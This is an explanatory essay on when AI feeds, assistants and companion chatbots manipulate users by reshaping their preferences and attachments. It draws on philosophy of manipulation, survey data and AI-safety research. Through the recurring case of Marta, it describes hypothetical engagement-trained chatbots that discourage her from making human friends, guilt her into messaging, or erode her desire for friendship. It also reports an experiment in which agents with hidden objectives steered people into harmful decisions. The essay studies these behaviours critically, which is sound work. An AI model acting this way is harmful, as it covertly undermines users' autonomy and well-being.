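# AI that shapes users' preferences and sense of belonging to keep them satisfied: the ethics of manipulation

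## Satisfying people and changing what satisfies them

Software can satisfy people by giving them what they want. It can also change what they want, or whom they feel close to, until they are easy to satisfy. Advertisers, preachers and parents faced the question of when it is wrong to change people in this way before AI existed. The question matters again because companies now train AI systems on how people respond to them. These systems are the feeds that rank videos and posts, assistants such as ChatGPT, and chatbots that people keep as friends or partners. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawmakers mostly discuss the subject as manipulation, which roughly means influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion (showing a person reasons she can weigh) and that people usually think is wrong.

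Marta, an invented user, is 52. She moved to a new city for work two years ago and knows nobody there she would call on a bad evening. She tells an AI assistant that she would like more friends.

The assistant could help Marta find friends by looking up a choir that takes beginners, helping her word a message to an old colleague who lives nearby, and reminding her on Tuesday that rehearsal starts at seven. If this works, it gives her the friends she wanted by changing her circumstances, mostly without changing her.

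The AI could instead persuade her that she already has enough close friends, by telling her that most people her age have no more than she does. She would still want the same thing, but would now believe she has it. Whether this helps her depends largely on whether the claim is true. Lonely people sometimes overlook those who care for them, and a good friend would tell them so, but making up a statistic to convince them would be lying.

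The assistant could instead make her stop wanting friends. Month after month, it agrees that people are tiring, praises her independence, and suggests something pleasant to do on every free evening. It need not tell her anything false. By the end, her circumstances are the same and her beliefs about them are accurate, but she no longer wants friends.

An AI could also become Marta's friend. It asks about her day, remembers her sister's name, and answers at three in the morning. Marta still wants friends, and the AI does part of what a friend does. People disagree about how large a part, and so about whether the AI satisfies her want or only makes her feel it less.

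If Marta were asked a year later how satisfied she is, on a scale from one to ten, she might answer nine in all of these cases. A company that sees only her score can't tell which case it has brought about. To tell, it would need to know whom she sees, what she believes about them, whether that belief is true, and whether she still wants more.

In practice, satisfying people and changing what satisfies them can also overlap. A chatbot that keeps Marta company in the evenings may weaken her desire for human company without saying anything against it. Changing people's beliefs often changes their desires too. If Marta learns that the choir rehearses in a freezing church, she may stop wanting to join, and nobody would object. A desire she holds for its own sake is a harder case, because no fact about churches or colleagues gives her a reason to drop it.

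### Preference, satisfaction, belonging

A preference is a person's disposition to favour one option or outcome over another. It differs from a desire, which has a single object. For example, Marta may desire both a quiet night and company, but prefer company. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for a new science of how AI alters what people want. They define preference much more widely, as any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about liking or disliking. This definition usefully includes habits and emotional reactions, but it doesn't require a preference to outlast the moment, as a disposition must. Nearly every passing mood then counts as a change of preference, which makes the claim that AI changes preferences too easily true.

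Nobody observes a preference directly. Economists often infer it from people's choices ("revealed preference"), while other researchers ask people what they prefer ("stated preference"), and both methods can mislead. Suppose Marta stays in on Tuesday and watches videos. An observer who assumes she is acting rationally concludes that she prefers videos to the choir, while one who assumes she is shy, tired and bad at following through concludes that she prefers the choir but failed to act on it. Both explanations fit her behavior. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that observation alone cannot reveal both how rational a person is and what she prefers, unless the observer adds normative assumptions. Asking her is also unreliable, because people slant their answers and the wording of a question can sway them.

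"Satisfaction" has two meanings that ordinary speech doesn't separate. It can mean that a person gets what she prefers or that she feels content. Executors who carry out a will satisfy the dead person's preferences without making her feel content. Marta could find friends and feel no better for it, or she could take a sedative and feel content without any. If an assistant removes her desire for friends, she may well feel content. She would then have everything she now prefers but lack what she preferred a year ago, so somebody has to choose which preferences to use in judging whether she is satisfied.

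Belonging is the sense of being accepted in lasting relationships with others who care. People can have this sense without the relationships, and a chatbot can supply it. Whether the chatbot cares about them is a separate question, which is why a chatbot friend raises a problem that a video feed does not.

### The systems and how many people use them

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks the items a user sees, such as videos or posts. Most such systems infer tastes from what people do. Franklin and colleagues report that platforms have widely dropped systems that also draw on users' own ratings, because they predicted behaviour less well. Predicting behaviour suits the platforms, which want people to click, buy and stay longer. Engagement is the industry's term for measured use of this kind, whether in clicks, minutes or messages. It often goes along with satisfaction,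 but a person who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it the next day has been engaged without being satisfied in either sense.

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing personal relationship. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define companions by their design for sustained social and emotional interaction, but add that some users build the same kind of relationship with general-purpose assistants.

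Many people use those assistants. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's own figure of 1.2 billion weekly users as of late September. By December, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which relays a press briefing. Subscribers can now have agents that act without a prompt, so Marta's Tuesday reminder is plausible.

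In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. ChatGPT is used by 44%, up from 34% a year before. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report from a May poll that 65% of adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. The two polls differ in date and wording, so a fair reading is that between half and two thirds of American adults use this kind of AI.

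Far fewer people use chatbots for company than for information, and the number depends heavily on what pollsters count. Pew Research Center found that 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports higher shares for that age group, with 20% using them for support and 7% for companionship. Among American teenagers, Nguyen and colleagues cite 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support.

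Set beside Pew's 4%, the headline number in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) looks startling: 27% of American adults. But the centre, which belongs to Elon University, counted everybody who uses AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and its list of purposes runs from romantic chat and comfort in loneliness to plain amusement. The sample also came from adults who are online; Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes how the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 of them in May to find 1,000 such users. Only a third of the group regard their AI as a friend. Lee Rainie, who directs the centre, gave that as roughly 8% of the broader population in Hindustan Times' *Are we giving up on each other when we befriend AI bots?*

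The highest figure comes from online surveys by the polling company Gallup, in which 33% of more than 16,000 young people around the world said they had an AI companion. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports this, quoting the news site 404 Media. About 93% of the young people surveyed reported at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those with an AI companion cannot be using it to make up for having no friends at all.

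People can end up with something other than what they came to a chatbot for. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service on which people design and talk to chatbot characters. Just under 12% named companionship as their main motive, yet half described the chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. People may have come for amusement and grown attached, but the results fit equally well with the possibility that they wanted a friend from the start and gave the survey a less embarrassing reason.

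### How a score shapes a system

Suppose a company trains a chatbot for people like Marta by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Engineers first write a reward function, a rule for scoring what happens. In this case, the score is the number of messages a user sends over the following week, and training pushes the system to make it as high as possible. In each round, the chatbot talks to many thousands of users, with some random variation in its replies. A program calculates the score that followed each reply, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the chatbot's internal settings so that replies like those that came before high scores become more likely and those like the low-scoring ones become less likely.

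No step in this loop checks why a score went up. If warm and useful replies bring Marta back, the chatbot will produce more of them. It will also produce more faintly discouraging remarks about the choir if one keeps her at home on Tuesday and she sends forty messages that evening instead of none. Nobody at the company wrote these remarks in, and perhaps nobody there knows about them. The chatbot can learn to make them without having a plan or understanding loneliness, as long as it produces them often enough during training and they raise the score by more than the rest of the reward function lowers it.

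Measuring satisfaction by users' ratings instead does not remove the problem. Developers also train assistants on people's ratings of their replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and Nguyen and colleagues note that this method can create incentives to shape what users believe. This training rewards whatever leads Marta to give high ratings, and she may give very high ones if she has learned to expect little. A score based on how many human friends she has would match her request better, but the company cannot see that number, and she may not want it to. The strength of the incentive to change her depends partly on how far into the future the score extends, which mathematical models can make precise.

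People's preferences can also change without any persuasive remark. In the causal model that Franklin and colleagues propose, preferences and behaviour shape each other, and people tend to like what they find easy to do. Suppose Marta stays in for a few Tuesdays because the feed is good. Staying in becomes a habit, and talking to strangers gets harder for want of practice, so she likes it less. The recommender system then adjusts her feed to suit someone who stays in. Franklin and colleagues warn that this can become a runaway feedback loop. However, their model is a sketch assembled from separate bodies of research and does not measure any platform's actual effects on people.

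### Why changing people is not itself the complaint

None of this yet shows that anybody has done wrong. People change one another's wants all the time. A good literature teacher can get a boy who wants to be outside to want to finish the novel. She can't do it by serving the preferences he came in with, and argument alone won't work, because he can't weigh the reasons for loving Chekhov until he has read some. A friend who drags Marta to one rehearsal may leave her wanting something new. A therapist may work for months to help a client who dreads company begin to seek it out.

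Even removing a want can be kind. Therapists help people stop craving the approval of a father who will never give it. If Marta's wish for friends came mainly from envy of a popular cousin, she might be glad to lose it.

A rule against changing preferences would also be impossible to keep. A feed has to put something first, an assistant has to answer in some tone, and if Franklin and colleagues are right, the setting in which people choose always has some influence on what they come to like. Keeping Marta's tastes fixed would interfere with them too, since tastes change on their own.

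Nudging is the practice of arranging choices so that people more easily pick what is good for them. Its defenders say that it influences behaviour without closing off any option, and that it guides people towards goals they already hold. Franklin and colleagues reply that influencing behaviour also changes preferences. If so, nudgers can no longer treat people's existing goals as a fixed standard. But schools and friendships also change preferences by influencing behaviour, so the reply does not show on its own that software does anything worse.

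Their way of distinguishing acceptable change from manipulation relies on two kinds of wants about wants. A meta-preference concerns which preferences to have. Marta, for example, may want to be someone who enjoys company. A "preference-change preference" concerns how a preference comes about. Marta may be happy for a friend to persuade her but resent being worn down, even if the result would be the same. Therapists usually do well by both standards, because their clients want the change, know that it is the aim, and can leave. A chatbot that disparages the choir because such remarks once raised a score does badly by both. The case of substitute friends is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues, who study the harms of AI companions, hold that attachment to an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's well-being or autonomy. A deeper difficulty is that wants about wants can also change,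 so a system good enough at changing what Marta likes might also change what she wants to like.

The first question is which ways of changing a person's wants, beliefs and attachments are wrong, and why. The second is whether the feeds, assistants and companions now in use change people in those ways. Users' own impressions will not settle the second question. Rainie and Anderson found that 22% of American users of large language models have felt manipulated by them, but some of those people may have mistaken a bad answer for manipulation, and anyone whose wants changed without their noticing would not have reported it.

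## What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers who write about manipulation mostly start with two people and only later ask about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to do X when she plans to do Y. He has given her his reasons and failed to convince her, and he won't use force. He could still charm her until she wants to please him, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, nag her, or convince her that her friends will reject her. He could also make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or make it clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y (emotional blackmail).

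Most people would call most of these tactics manipulation, though the details matter. For example, if Y is seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating Tonya by making her feel guilty about it. It is harder to say what the tactics have in common. None of them is coercion or rational persuasion, but neither is dressing up for a job interview or singing a baby to sleep. Anyone who defines manipulation that broadly and considers it always wrong has to conclude that people may influence each other only by argument.

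### Getting round reason, and staying hidden

None of Irving's tactics fits the old idea that a manipulator bypasses a person's reason. His threat to sulk, for example, works because Tonya thinks about it. Subliminal advertising would fit the idea perfectly if a viewer could see the words "Drink Coke" too briefly to notice and then buy a Coke without any thought, as people imagine, but it almost certainly doesn't work that way.

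Under a looser version, any influence that works through something other than reasons is manipulative. That would include showing a photograph of a diseased lung to smokers who already know the risk, and a father asking his son how he would feel if somebody hit him. A defender could reply that feelings are often reasonable, as fear of lung cancer is. That seems right, but the definition still doesn't separate manipulative appeals to feeling from other ones.

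Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a person can be manipulated without any damage to their reasoning. In his example, a candidate named Green runs for president of the United States only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she centred her campaign on this, so she asks pollsters which policies voters care about, adopts the popular ones whether or not she supports them, and argues for them well. Once elected, she aggressively pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may even have been correct. In that case, her voters drew the right conclusions from good arguments, yet Green still seems to have manipulated them. She chose her arguments because they would win votes, and would have chosen others if those had won more.

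One could object that Green plays down what she is running for, and that this concealment, rather than her arguments, may be what bothers people. In another of Gorin's examples, a man also conceals his aim. He gives someone two months of honest, sensible advice so that she will believe an enormous lie when he tells it, but he has to leave the country before he can. She misjudges him, though she reasons well about everything else.

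Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition explains cases in which somebody exploits a quirk of human thinking. Gorin describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to give her. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10% do not, and she "refuses" it. She can weigh the number, but she doesn't notice how his choice of which number to give her affects her decision.

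The definition also suits software, because users rarely see why an item came first in their feed. AI researchers still use it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her.

But people also manipulate each other in full view. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, collects several such cases. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. He tells her all weekend that she will make her parents sick with fear. She sees exactly what he is doing, but she feels terribly guilty anyway and cancels. In another, a woman who works in targeted advertising sees more and more adverts for baby products as her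 thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk also objects that if influence has to stay hidden to be manipulation, a customer can stop a car salesman's flattery from being manipulation just by seeing through it. He worries that governments would then teach customers to be more alert instead of restraining salesmen. This objection is less convincing than his examples, because most people would say that the salesman tried to manipulate her and failed, and a law can forbid trying. But Mike succeeds even though Janice sees what he is doing, so distinguishing between trying and succeeding doesn't defend the hidden-influence view against that example.

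### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating someone means trying to get her beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice at hand. The model case is Shakespeare's Iago, who falsely convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful and makes him jealous without cause. On this view, which philosophers call the trickery account, deception is one kind of manipulation. Gaslighting is another, because it makes people trust their own judgment less than they should.

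Noggle means the standards that the influencer accepts. This keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since someone who says something false but believes it is not lying. On Noggle's account, a grandmother who is terrified of draughts does not manipulate children when she frightens them about open windows, because she thinks the fear is fitting. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer objective standards, under which she could still be manipulating them despite her sincerity. The choice of standard is especially important for software, which may have no opinion about which fears are fitting.

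Mike's case is a problem for Noggle as well. Barnhill specifies that Mike thinks Janice ought to feel guilty, so by his own standards he hasn't tricked her into anything. Emotional blackmail needn't involve a false belief or a misplaced feeling either. If Irving says he will sulk and means it, Tonya is right to believe him, and what she dreads really is unpleasant.

The pressure account holds that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it and could say no, but he takes it because refusing would be awkward. The account covers nagging, peer pressure and sulking, but it leaves out Iago, who attaches no penalty to anything Othello might do. So most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that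 it is one form of manipulation. Even that claim is too broad, since a library fine puts pressure on borrowers without manipulating them.

An obvious response is to join the two accounts with an "or". In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The weakness condition handles the library fine, but it is still unclear why two such different things both count as manipulation. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both lead people into mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgment. The claim about pressure is doubtful, since Tonya may give in to Irving because she correctly judges that a peaceful week is worth more to her than Y.

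Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, gives up on a strict definition. He thinks cases resemble clear examples of manipulation to the degree that they share features such as exploiting a psychological weakness or being hard to see through. He may be right about the word, but his account only partly helps someone decide whether a particular chatbot manipulates its users. Barnhill offers the more practical advice of naming the feature of the influence that prompted the accusation and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem.

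### Not caring whether people see reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that a person manipulates someone if she aims to make him do, think or feel something and disregards whether her method shows him any reasons there are for it. He calls this disregard carelessness, negligence or, more recently, indifference. A manipulator can still plan with great care. Iago does, but he would tell a true story or a false one, depending on which served him better.

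The account covers both trickery and pressure, since liars and naggers both use whatever works. It also covers candidate Green, whose arguments are good only because good arguments happened to win votes, and it explains how people can manipulate without a plan. Klenk points out in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that people who sulk may simply be consumed by the need to get their way.

Mike's case is harder for Klenk's account than Klenk allows. Klenk says the account correctly classifies Mike as a manipulator. But Mike thinks the guilt is deserved, so he may well believe that he is showing Janice a real reason to stay at home. Klenk would have to add that Mike would have said the same things even without that belief, a detail that isn't in the story.

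The account also covers much ordinary kindness. A mother who sings her baby to sleep chooses the song because it works, and there is no reason she could show the baby. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, and even that coercion may be one kind of manipulation, but he treats whether any of this is wrong as a separate question. His position is consistent, but it means that calling an influence manipulative no longer implies that anything is wrong with it.

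### Manipulation without intent

Most of these accounts assume that manipulation involves someone's intention. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) repeats an example by the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which a person apologises for manipulating a friend but says she didn't mean to and didn't realise she was doing it. The apology sounds odd, whereas it should sound normal if unwitting manipulation were common.

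Yet people do seem to manipulate without knowing it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which some part of her presumably wants, though she has never consciously intended it. Baron herself requires only that manipulators aim to get their way and are reckless about how, not that they be aware of it. Small children can also be manipulative long before they can form the plans that some accounts require.

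Software may influence people without any hidden intention behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests different screens and notifications and keeps whichever get people to use a platform more. It could end up with a design that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen it. Some philosophers would say that this is not manipulation because nobody intended it, and others would say that it is manipulation in a looser sense. The fault could also lie with designers who took too little care over what their system might learn.

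Klenk defines manipulation by the function of an influence rather than the intention behind it. A subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whoever thought of it. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, gives the example of YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which picks videos to serve a goal such as keeping people watching. If it offers an extremist video, it does so because the video serves that goal, regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch it.

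A feed has to put something first, and a defender of the algorithm can point this out. The Encyclopedia answers this kind of defence with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded underground train on his way to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, and he uses this as cover to push a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. He could have avoided that push, even though some bumping was unavoidable.

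A stronger objection is that indifference is too broad a criterion for manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that learn to order maths exercises so that pupils learn the most. Such a program is useful only because it changes what pupils believe, and its training need not include any check on whether an exercise shows them a reason for anything. Klenk concedes that avoiding classing too many AI systems as manipulative remains a key challenge.

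He could narrow the account by asking why an output scored well. If pupils learn most from exercises that show why a method works, the program selected those exercises, in effect, because they reveal reasons. A video that scored well because it was infuriating was not selected for revealing reasons. The same training method can therefore produce manipulation in one product and honest teaching in another. But somebody would have to run experiments to find out what drove the score.

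### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and their co-authors Henry Ashton and David Krueger approach the problem as AI researchers. They ask how one could test a machine for each feature that philosophers use to define manipulation, but they do not settle on a definition themselves.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when that behaviour raises its reward in training. Researchers can test for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. Suppose a feed's choice of post affects Marta's mood, her mood affects whether she clicks tomorrow, and training rewards tomorrow's clicks. A path then runs from the system's choice through her mood to its reward, so the system has an incentive to control her mood. The diagram shows only that the incentive exists, and a system with too little data or training may never learn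 to act on it. A language model can also pick up manipulative phrases by imitating the novels and websites in its training text, without any reward for manipulation. Drawing the diagram also takes judgment, because it is often hard to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences.

Intent is supposed to separate systems that reliably act on such an incentive from those that do so by chance. A system that is still exploring might make one cruel remark at random and earn a reward for it. Carroll and his co-authors would not want to call that manipulation. They count a system as having intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition leaves open whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what it does.

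One test for intent is whether the system had alternatives, could foresee the result and benefited from it. But engineers often can't tell what a model foresees. Another test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts. For example, engineers could simulate users who leave when they get angry. If the feed then replaces infuriating posts with something else that keeps these users, this suggests that it had been showing the posts to hold attention. There is no consensus on which test to use, or on how much intent is enough to make an influence manipulative.

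People can also give an AI an objective and let it choose the methods. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without explicit instructions about which tactics to use. Whoever set those objectives intended the steering but did not choose the particular remarks that produced it.

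Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask them directly, but people may be wrong about how the system works, and they tend to say yes when asked whether a system has influenced them. Researchers can also measure covertness indirectly by testing how well people predict what the system will do next, since hidden influence is less likely when people understand the system.

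Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that a person who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, while one who knows and doesn't agree is being coerced. Janice is a counterexample. She knows what her father is doing and hasn't agreed to it, but he hasn't coerced her, because she could still get on the plane. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the same framework to European law, is more cautious, arguing that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but that relying on it can backfire.

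To test for harm, researchers compare how a person fares with how she would have fared without the system. Her state before she signed up is not an adequate baseline because people change anyway, often for the better, so researchers have to estimate how she would have changed. They also have to decide what "without the system" means, since it could be a feed in date order, a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed. Even with a good estimate, somebody has to judge whether the difference is bad. If a feed makes people more conservative than they would have become, observers will disagree about whether it has harmed them.

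Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and whether they approve of a change after it has happened. This reduces the guesswork, but a platform that makes money from their time has a conflict of interest in acting on the answers.

### Four cases

Invented cases show where the accounts differ. Paul wants to stop smoking and has told a coaching app that his reasons are his cough, his daughter and the money. When he reports a craving, the app shows him one of these reasons and nothing else, because its makers want him to remember why he is quitting.

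Marta's feed has come to favour posts that provoke outrage because they hold attention. All evening, it shows her accurate posts about a parking dispute in her city, starting with the most infuriating.

After two days without a message from Marta, a companion chatbot tells her it supposes she has better company now. Its makers trained it to increase the number of messages she sends.

Marta has also asked a therapy bot to help with her dread of walking into a choir rehearsal. When she writes "panic", the bot writes "nerves", and it describes her pounding heart as her body getting ready. It doesn't tell her that it is rewording her descriptions. The new descriptions are at least as accurate as hers.

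| Account | Smoking coach | Outrage feed | Sulking chatbot | Therapy bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly | No | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason, loosely | No | Yes, through anger | Yes, through guilt | Partly: the wording works whether or not she weighs it |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless she knows how it ranks posts | No | Yes |
| Trickery, by objective standards | No | Yes, if her anger exceeds what the dispute deserves | Yes, if nobody is actually hurt | No |
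| Pressure | Only if it nags | No | Yes | No |
| Indifference | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on why its makers chose the wording |

Most people would probably object to the feed and the chatbot and accept the coach and the therapy bot. The hidden-influence account gets two of these cases wrong, because it implies that the therapy bot is manipulative and that the chatbot, which sulks openly, is not. The trickery account matches all four judgments if trickery is defined by objective standards. Noggle defines it by the influencer's standards, which leaves the feed unclear because the feed has no view about how angry Marta should be.

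Judging whether anger matches a parking dispute requires deciding how much anger the dispute deserves, and an engineer or regulator who decides that will often be taking sides. The indifference criterion avoids this judgment because it depends only on what the feed selects for. It leads to nearly the same verdicts, but applying it requires facts about training and design that users and outside researchers seldom have. For example, the therapy bot's makers were indifferent if they tested fifty words and kept "nerves" because it calmed people fastest, but not if they chose it because it was the better description.

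Small changes to the cases also change the verdicts. If the app learnt that mentioning Paul's daughter works best and mentioned her forty times a day, it would be nagging him, even though the reason it gave was a good one. If Marta got the chatbot's message from a human friend who really was hurt, her guilt might be fitting. The message would still put pressure on her, but without trickery.

### When manipulation is wrong, and why

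Allen Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrongful influence. He argues that moral arguments should rest on facts about what somebody did, and this definition supplies none. If "manipulative" just means "wrong", then calling a feed manipulative cannot explain what is wrong with it.

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving can trick her into revealing where it is, he should. The harder question is whether anything still counts against the trick. On one view, manipulation is always wrong to some extent ("pro tanto" wrong), but saving the city outweighs that wrong. On another, manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and in some situations the presumption lapses and the manipulation is not wrong at all.

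One way to decide whether anything counts against a manipulative act is to ask whether it would have been better to get the same result honestly. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Many people would approve but still wish he had found another way, so something counts against what he did. Nobody has the same regret about a footballer who feints left and runs right. Baron therefore combines the two views, holding that the presumption against manipulation sometimes doesn't apply at all, and that where it does, other considerations can still outweigh it.

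Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He counts as manipulation the small non-rational things people do to put one another at ease, and argues that something so useful to social life can't be inherently bad. But this conclusion follows largely from his broad definition, and anyone who accepts that definition still has to explain what makes some manipulation bad.

The therapy bot falls between the footballer and the abusive partner. Gorin discusses a doctor who frames a statistic to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that fits her own considered judgment. He says the doctor manipulates her but that this is in no way wrong, because she is not responding well enough to reasons and has good reason, by her own standards, to make that decision. Marta also has good reason by her own standards, since she asked for help with her dread. But she may be responding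 well enough to reasons, at least when she is sitting calmly at home. If the rewording would work just as well after the bot explained it, the bot should explain it, and she has a mild complaint if it doesn't.

Harm makes manipulation worse, but it isn't all that is wrong with it. Using flattery to drain someone's savings is worse than using it to sell her a scarf because it harms her more. Yet when Irving manipulates Tonya to keep her away from her abuser, he does her good, and his method still seems regrettable.

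Another answer is that manipulators treat people as things. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator chooses reasons for their effect, not because they justify anything. Massimo Renzo thinks the wrong is more specific. A manipulator depends on his victim's ability to think and choose, and uses it for his own purposes. Renzo holds that this is wrong even when the purpose is her happiness, because she was entitled to decide whether and how to pursue it. This account fits Green and Iago well. It fits a feed less well, because a ranking program can't respect or disrespect anyone. The complaint has to be against the company, which built a system to influence Marta without asking what it would do to her.

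Patricia Greenspan instead holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between two people. People expect a car salesman to flatter them, but flattery from a doctor would violate those terms, and so, presumably, would flattery from something that a company sells as a friend. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. On her view we don't need to settle the definition of manipulation, but she has to find an independent right behind every wrongful case. It isn't obvious which of Janice's rights her father infringes by telling her that he will worry.

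The most common answer is that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. Sarah Buss doubts this, pointing out that manipulators usually leave the choice to their victims and that people willingly put up with a good deal of manipulation, especially when they are falling in love. Her critics reply that false beliefs make a person less able to reach her goals, even if she makes every choice herself. That reply works for Othello, but not for the assistant that talked Marta out of wanting friends, because she ended up with accurate beliefs and made all her own choices. If she has lost some autonomy, it must be because the desires she now acts on are in some way not hers.

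## When a changed desire is still a person's own

A hungry fox sees ripe grapes on a high vine, can't reach them, and tells himself that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used this fable to criticize the utilitarian idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. If somebody is handing out grapes, the fox's lack of interest is a poor reason to give him none. Leaving him out seems to do him no harm, but he stopped wanting grapes only because he believed he would never get them.

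Elster called the fox's new preference adaptive, meaning that the fox formed it by adjusting his wants to what he thought he could have. The assistant that talked Marta out of wanting friends left her in a similar position. She is content, but the assistant produced that contentment, so it can't justify what the assistant did. Unlike the fox, who couldn't climb the vine, Marta could have joined the choir any Tuesday, but her wants had narrowed to what the assistant could offer.

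Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, uses adaptive preferences to argue against measuring people's welfare by how content they are. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his remark that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still rank high in happiness if he has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen prefers to look at people's capabilities, what they are actually able to do and be.

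In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Martha Nussbaum (2001) took up the same problem for women. She has drawn up a list of central capabilities, and when people don't want something on it, she treats their preference as adaptive if injustice, ignorance or unthinking habit has deformed it. Her list includes affiliation with other people, so she would presumably distrust Marta's indifference to friends. She would also distrust the company's survey, since Marta may have answered nine out of ten because she is grateful for very little.

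Some evidence suggests that people's circumstances shape their wants in this way. Robeyns describes a study by Tania Burchardt of British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. Someone looking only at their choices would have concluded that the poorer ones just liked school less.

### In defence of settling for less

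La Fontaine ends his version of the fable of the fox and the grapes by asking whether the fox did better to dismiss the grapes than to complain. Elster uses the line as an epigraph to his chapter, and the point has some merit. A runner who ruins her knee and takes up swimming may love it within a year. She would be no better off if she spent that year wishing she could still run marathons.

Elster distinguishes the fox in the fable of the sour grapes from people who knowingly shape their desires to fit what they can have. He calls this character planning and considers it good for autonomy, or at least not bad in the same way. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) gives the example of a woman who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. Her poverty may be unjust, but she has done nothing foolish. Elster also quotes the economist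 Serge-Christophe Kolm, who wrote that the fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

Critics also find it insulting to dismiss adapted desires. People who say "she wants this because she is poor" can easily go on to say "we know better than she does what she wants", as Western academics have often done with women in poor countries. Serene Khader thinks adaptive preferences are real, but warns that outsiders looking for them may attribute a person's choice to her mind when the cause is an obstacle in her way, overlook a trade-off she is making, or fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of living well. Outsiders can easily make the same mistakes about people who spend their evenings with a chatbot. One may work nights, another may want friends but want sleep more, and another may be happy alone.

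The political philosopher Jessica Begon argues that a preference can be a poor guide to what society owes a person without being irrational or bad for her, which makes it less insulting to discount that preference. On this view, a regulator could refuse to treat Marta's contentment as proof that the company did nothing wrong and still think she is sensible to be content.

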